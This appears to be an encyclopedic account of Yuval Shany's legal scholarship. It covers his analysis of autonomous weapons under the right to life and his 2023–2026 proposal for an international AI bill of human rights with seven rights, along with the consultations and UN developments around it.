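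Shany's most important contribution to the project's central question is a 2025 article, *How far can you go?*, on how far judges and expert committees can stretch existing treaties. He asks whether it is legitimate or practical to read so many protections into one treaty article that it becomes a "mega-human right". The question applies to his own record, given the breadth of General Comment No. 36.

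Most of the output so far is legal analysis. None of the listed titles refers to the planned interviews about whether the people concerned consider the new protections effective and legitimate. With two years of the grant remaining, the project has described the three generations in more detail but has not yet shown which protects users best.

### Autonomous weapons and the right to life

In an interview for Software Engineering Daily's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Shany traced his interest in autonomous weapons to his years on the UN Committee. His fullest discussion of them under the right to life is the article *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?* (2024). He had submitted it by 2023, and it appeared in 2025 in the *Ljubljana Law Review*'s 2024 volume. It addresses what would establish that an autonomous weapon conforms with the right to life, a question that General Comment No. 36 left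 open.

Shany examines three objections to these weapons. The first is that a machine cannot apply the laws of war. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, sometimes by a gesture or a tone of voice, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Shany accepts that present systems may fail at both tasks. But he insists on comparing them with real soldiers, who get tired, panic and sometimes break the law deliberately, and he expects machines to become more accurate eventually. Because a machine's survival matters less than a soldier's, an army could also program it to fire only after it has come under fire. Some lawyers go further and argue that if machines proved better at sparing civilians, armies might have a duty to use them.

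The second objection concerns mercy. The law often permits killing that a decent soldier would avoid, for example when the enemy is a child with a rifle or a retreating unit that is unlikely to fight again. A machine that followed only the law would shoot. Shany replies that human emotions also include fear and the desire for revenge, and that programmers could build in merciful rules, such as never using lethal weapons against children.

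He finds the third group of objections the hardest to answer. A machine that kills based on a risk calculation treats its victim as a set of data, which is hard to reconcile with human dignity. It cannot bear moral responsibility, and the people who designed and deployed it may not have understood it well enough to be held responsible instead. Its reasoning may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards. Shany sees no satisfactory technical solution to these problems. However, he notes that armies already use torpedoes and drones with limited human control, and that an officer who approves a computer's targets may be doing little more than pressing a button. If so, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would leave much of the problem unsolved.

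The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and strictly limit the rest. Shany points out that the ICRC was calling for new law, not claiming that existing law already banned all such weapons. In his view, the ICRC also avoided the difficult case, in which machines follow the law better than soldiers do.

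Shany argues that human rights law suits that case better than the laws of war because it recognises dignity and requires states to investigate deaths. In his view, the right to life therefore counts against an autonomous weapon as long as its performance is unproven or nobody can be held accountable for it. The right may favour the weapon once there is enough evidence that the weapon complies with the law and once safeguards provide supervision beforehand, control during use and accountability afterwards.

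This conclusion is weaker than the analysis before it. If delegating the decision to kill is an affront to dignity, better accuracy does not remove the affront. Shany also expects humans to be less able to understand and control these machines as they become more capable, so the safeguards he requires may become unattainable just as the weapons become accurate enough to justify. He acknowledges a trade-off between performance and control but does not say how much of one to give up for the other.

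Opponents of the weapons reject the trade-off. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, argues that states must not delegate the choice of targets to sensors, because no human conscience is engaged at the moment of killing. Human Rights Watch also objects that developing and training AI weapons would probably require mass surveillance, which violates the right to privacy. Shany's article does not address this objection. Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024), in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence*, extend the discussion to policing, where the case for the machine is weaker because police may kill only as a last resort to protect life, and a robot has no life of its own to defend.

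Shany soon moved closer to the opponents. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than humans do. They answer the dilemma that the earlier article had left to policymakers, concluding that better compliance with the law is not enough to justify letting a machine decide whom to kill.

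## The Oxford fellowship and the proposed AI bill of human rights, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, as his second European Research Council project was starting, Shany became a visiting researcher at the Institute for Ethics in AI, part of Oxford University's philosophy faculty. He stayed for 2024–25 as one of the first members of its Accelerator Fellowship Programme and devoted the fellowship to a proposal for an international AI bill of human rights. He also taught at King's College London during these years.

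Shany explained his reasons in *AI and Human Rights* (2025), an episode of the programme's podcast, Accelerating AI Ethics. The treaty he had monitored at the UN dates from 1966, when artificial intelligence was close to science fiction. Governments would have to regulate the technology, but they also want it for their armies and security services. Private companies now hold much of the power that human rights law was designed to restrain in governments. Shany asked whether a company that uses an algorithm to moderate what people post should be allowed to do only what the law authorises, as a government is, or anything the law does not forbid, as a business is.

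In *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, Shany remarked in November 2024 that discussions of an AI bill of rights tend to return to a core list that legal and policy documents already recognise. He wanted to extend that list. European law already limits automated decisions, but he thought people might also have a claim, in some settings, to deal with a human being, such as a human doctor, nurse or professor.

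### The consultations of 2025

The programme organised four consultations in 2025, each with a human rights centre: the Bonavero Institute in Oxford, the Geneva Academy, Harvard's Human Rights Program and the Centre for Human Rights in Pretoria. Shany wanted to hear from the UN system and the global South as well as from Western academics, and to find out what was politically plausible. He reported the results that November in a white paper, *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*.

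Most participants thought human rights standards written specifically for AI would be useful, but they disagreed about whether a new bill of rights was essential. Some preferred to let judges and scholars extend existing law gradually, or to work sector by sector. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so these critics remain anonymous.

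Alondra Nelson joined the debate in London on 10 July 2025. She had been the architect of the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a non-binding guide to protecting Americans from harmful automated systems. According to Rivers's *London Consultations on the need for, and feasibility of, an International AI*, Nelson warned against the idea that AI is fundamentally incompatible with existing rights and wanted strong international standards to counter that idea. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, closed the event with a poem.

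Shany was still revising his list of rights. In London he argued for a right to "data integrity" as a protection against deepfakes. In the podcast, published in August, he described five groups of rights and said he was not attached to any particular number. By November there were seven, because manipulation and accountability had become separate rights, and he had moved data integrity under manipulation.

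### The case for new rights

The white paper starts with the protections existing law already offers. The rights to privacy and equality clearly apply to AI. Lawyers can derive a claim to medical AI from the right to health, and perhaps from the little-used right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Other protections are incomplete. A court must give reasons for its judgment, but no general human right obliges a private company to explain what its software did. Freedom of thought forbids taking complete control of someone's mind, but less clearly forbids weaker forms of influence. Existing law hardly addresses the wish to be treated by a human being.

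Many human rights lawyers resist adding new rights. They fear "rights inflation", in which each new right reduces the value of the others, and they share Shany's earlier worry that admitting gaps in the law could weaken existing ones. Shany replies that human rights law has often grown to meet new needs, as it did with the UN's 2006 convention on disability and the General Assembly's recognition of a right to a healthy environment in 2022. Most of his seven rights build on existing ones, and he presents the list as an addition that leaves existing law in force. His reply answers the fear of inflation better than the worry about admitting gaps, since a company's lawyers could still cite the proposal as evidence that current law does not bind their client.

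Shany then asks whether recent AI laws and declarations have already filled the gaps. He compares them with treaties such as the ICCPR, which protect everyone, create rights that people cannot lose, rank above ordinary law and place duties mainly on states. Such treaties are also moderately specific, typically with ten to thirty articles that each define a right and its permitted limits. He finds that few, if any, of the AI instruments fit this description.

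The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) is too abstract for Shany's purposes. Its article on transparency, for example, calls for "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks" but does not define "adequate". In the podcast, he compared such principles to "motherhood and apple pie". Participants in the negotiations told him that the drafters had considered a detailed list of rights but dropped it as politically unfeasible. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect and was not yet in force when he published the white paper in November 2025. A new committee, rather than the European Court of Human Rights, will monitor it once it takes effect.

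The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, by contrast contains long technical rules, such as those on when police may use live facial recognition, but often does not identify the human right at stake. It also exempts military and national security uses. Shany still credits the EU with settling some of these questions through open debate in the European Parliament.

The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Before most of it applied, the European Commission proposed changes known as the AI Omnibus. In February 2026, a group of organisations urged legislators to reject a change that would delete one of the Act's transparency rules. In a letter that appears on Access Now's *AI Act* page, they argued that the rule stops companies from evading the Act's core obligations.

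The closest model for Shany is the White House *Blueprint*. It lists five rights in about 234 words each, followed by the reasons for each right, its practical consequences and examples. But it applied only to the United States and was not binding, and the Trump administration abandoned it.

The remaining option, which some participants preferred, is for courts and expert committees to stretch the old treaties to fit. Shany had already questioned this approach in his 2025 article on stretching treaties. In the white paper he warns that it can provoke a political backlash and considers the results less legitimate than rules made by representative bodies. Courts have also issued few rulings on AI and human rights, so gradual interpretation has had little to build on.

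This criticism also applies in part to his own proposal. He wants representative bodies to write the new norms, but he would also accept a first text from an unelected body, such as a professional association or a university. Until governments turned that text into binding law, it would mainly influence how judges and committees interpret existing treaties. Shany partly answers the criticism by describing his list, which legislators remain free to change, as an invitation to public debate.

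### The seven rights

The white paper sets out the reasons for each right, its scope and its limits. In brief, the rights are:

1. **Access to AI systems.** People should be able to use safe, reliable and affordable AI where it is reasonably available, as far as public budgets allow.
2. **Privacy-related protection.** Safeguards should cover personal data from collection to output, and states should ban the most intrusive surveillance, such as systems that feed social scoring.
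3. **Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness.** Developers should test for and correct discrimination, including the kind that works through seemingly neutral data.
4. **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when AI is involved and, for important decisions, receive an understandable explanation that reflects how the system actually reached its result.
5. **Freedom from algorithmic manipulation.** Nobody should use AI to bypass a person's rational judgment by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, although mild nudges and ordinary advertising may be acceptable.
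6. **A human decision and human-to-human interaction.** People should be able to turn to a human for important decisions and in sensitive situations.
7. **Accountability for harm.** The people and companies along the chain from design to use should answer for the damage they cause, and victims should have a way to obtain a remedy.

A government may restrict any of these rights, but only by law, for a legitimate aim, and as far as is necessary and proportionate. Some of the rights also depend on what is technically possible. Shany accepts that good explanations may be unattainable for sophisticated systems, which would force a choice between giving up a useful system and using one that nobody can explain. He would weigh the system's usefulness against the harm it might do, so the right to an explanation would not always guarantee one.

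### A refused benefit and a parking fine

The sixth right is the most original. Two everyday cases show how it would work: a welfare office's software rejects a benefit application, and a city's automated system issues a parking fine.

The benefit decision clearly falls within the right, because Shany lists eligibility for welfare among the decisions with significant consequences. The office could not avoid the right by having an official sign off on whatever the software recommends, because Shany extends the right to recommendations that officials routinely follow. The office would have to tell the applicant that it uses AI. It could still use the software if a human supervised it effectively, or if the applicant could appeal to someone with real power to reconsider the case.

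The applicant would also have a right to deal with a person during the process. Shany writes that people can feel powerless or humiliated when they deal with a welfare officer, a doctor or a teacher. He argues that a machine cannot feel empathy and that it treats a person as a set of data, a point he also makes in his work on autonomous weapons.

In Shany's view, people can reasonably expect a city to automate parking tickets, just as they can expect a tax office to automate the calculation of a tax rate. He thinks cost and scale favour automation here. Drivers must still have an effective way to challenge a mistaken fine, but the city may charge a reasonable fee and set procedural conditions for the challenge.

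In both cases, an appeal to a human may be enough, which makes the right less demanding than its name suggests. A late correction is a nuisance for the driver, but someone who needs the benefit to pay the rent may suffer serious harm before an official reads the appeal. Shany's starting point is that people should be able, as far as possible, either to opt out of the automated process or to challenge its result before a human. He does not settle who chooses between the two, which could matter more to the benefit applicant than any other part of the right.

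Under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, an organisation may make a fully automated decision if the person explicitly agrees, a contract requires it, or a law with suitable safeguards allows it. Shany considers these exceptions too broad for a human right. Online consent is often a formality, and a company can use AI to manipulate people into giving it. A ticked box on the benefit form should therefore carry little weight, because a wrong decision could cause serious harm. In criminal trials and life-and-death medical decisions, he would not let consent replace human involvement at all. But if proper safeguards exist and someone clearly prefers the machine, perhaps because they expect it to be faster or less prejudiced than the official, he would respect that choice where possible.

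### Soft law and the duties of companies

Most participants in the consultations did not expect governments to agree on a global treaty, citing international tensions and the American administration's hostility to most AI regulation. They thought any treaty would probably be as diluted as the Council of Europe's. They were only slightly more hopeful about adding AI protocols to the regional human rights treaties. Many thought a non-binding text was the most realistic first step, and the white paper recommends one.

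Shany supports this plan with two precedents. Work on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights started during the Second World War, when a worldwide agreement seemed very unlikely. The writer H. G. Wells and the British politician Lord Sankey produced a draft in 1940, and the American Law Institute produced another in 1946. The UN adopted the declaration as soft law in 1948, and it became the basis for two treaties in 1966, the ICCPR and a covenant on economic and social rights.

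The other precedent is a framework on business and human rights that John Ruggie, a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, proposed in 2008. It became the UN Guiding Principles in 2011. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The principles influenced a 2024 EU directive that requires large companies to check for human rights problems in their operations and supply chains.

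The precedents show that soft law can become binding, but the process is slow. Eighteen years passed between the Universal Declaration and the two treaties, and Shany acknowledges that efforts to negotiate a treaty on business and human rights have so far failed. A timetable of decades is hard to reconcile with his own warning that there is "little time to waste". The precedents are also success stories, whereas a new government can drop a non-binding text, as happened with the White House *Blueprint*.

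Soft law also lets Shany postpone the question of whether human rights law can bind companies directly, though he believes it eventually should. Meanwhile, he wants AI companies to adopt detailed human rights policies and let internal or external reviewers check how the companies apply them to particular products. He points out that the published policies of Meta, Google and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are very general, and that major AI companies tend not to offer independent complaints procedures. Users and campaigners could hold a company to a list of specific rights, and in the podcast he hoped that the mere threat of lawsuits and public criticism would make companies more careful.

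Shany's proposals on accountability go beyond voluntary policies. When an AI system causes harm, its designer, seller and user can each blame the others, and the victim may be unable to prove who was at fault. Shany suggests that legislators could make companies liable without proof of fault in some cases, or require them to prove they were not responsible. He would also allow "safe harbours", which protect companies from liability if they follow the best industry standards, but would balance them with measures such as general compensation funds for victims.

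Companies often argue that AI changes too fast to regulate and that rules stifle innovation. Shany told Accelerating AI Ethics that declining to regulate is also a choice, which becomes harder to reverse as a technology spreads. He gave the example of governments now trying to limit children's access to social media, more than a decade after they let it grow unchecked. He accepted that checking products for human rights risks might slow their launch, perhaps by 10 per cent (a figure he gave only as an illustration), but he expected the products to be better.

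### The proposal in 2026

Shany lectured on the white paper in Tokyo on 10 January 2026, in Singapore on 16 January and in Seoul on 19 and 20 January, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany extends global dialogue on an International AI bill*. The NUS Faculty of Law's *Do we need a new International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2026) reports that he told the Singapore audience that if AI diagnoses illness better than doctors do, states might have a duty to make it available. Changrok Soh, his host at Korea University, later appeared at Oxford as chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, a post Shany had held. On 18 February, Shany discussed the white paper in Oxford with a panel that included Robert Spano, a former president of the European Court of Human Rights.

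People in UN circles also discussed his question, though the UN's human rights office was working mainly with existing law. In June it published a report on what that law requires of states at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to use. According to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)* page, the report centres on human rights due diligence, which means looking for possible harms and dealing with them. On 28 August Shany's Oxford institute and the Geneva Academy brought together a small group of experts to discuss whether the UN should set new standards. The Geneva Academy's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights Standard Setting* describes the meeting.

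Official concern was growing by then. In early September, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, called for global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits on advanced AI (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*). A week later, a committee of the British Parliament reached a conclusion close to Shany's. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose" (UK Parliament, 2026, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). But the committee recommended a national law with a single AI regulator, which a government can enact without waiting for international agreement.

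Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI held its first summit on AI and human rights on 5 October 2026. The institute's programme, *AI and Human Rights Summit*, opened with a video address by Türk. The speakers included Soh, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner Michael O'Flaherty, campaigners from AlgorithmWatch and Article 19, and staff from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An earlier version of the programme had called the first session "The Case for an International AI Bill of Human Rights", but the final title referred more generally to the human rights movement's response to AI. Shany reported afterwards that several prominent speakers had called for human rights to play a larger part in AI governance, which is well short of endorsing a bill.

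The next day the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Shany describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI and human rights. Thirteen states from four regions sponsored it. The resolution addresses many of the same topics as his list, including privacy, discrimination, transparency and explainability, accountability, accessibility and human oversight. In it, the Council asks states to consider human rights when they regulate AI and to address the harm AI systems do.

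The resolution is the closest any international body has come to Shany's proposal, but it does not turn these themes into a list of rights with defined scope and limits. Several of the themes appear only in the preamble, which gives the background and reasons for the resolution's requests. Shany welcomed the resolution but wrote that it "falls short in several ways".
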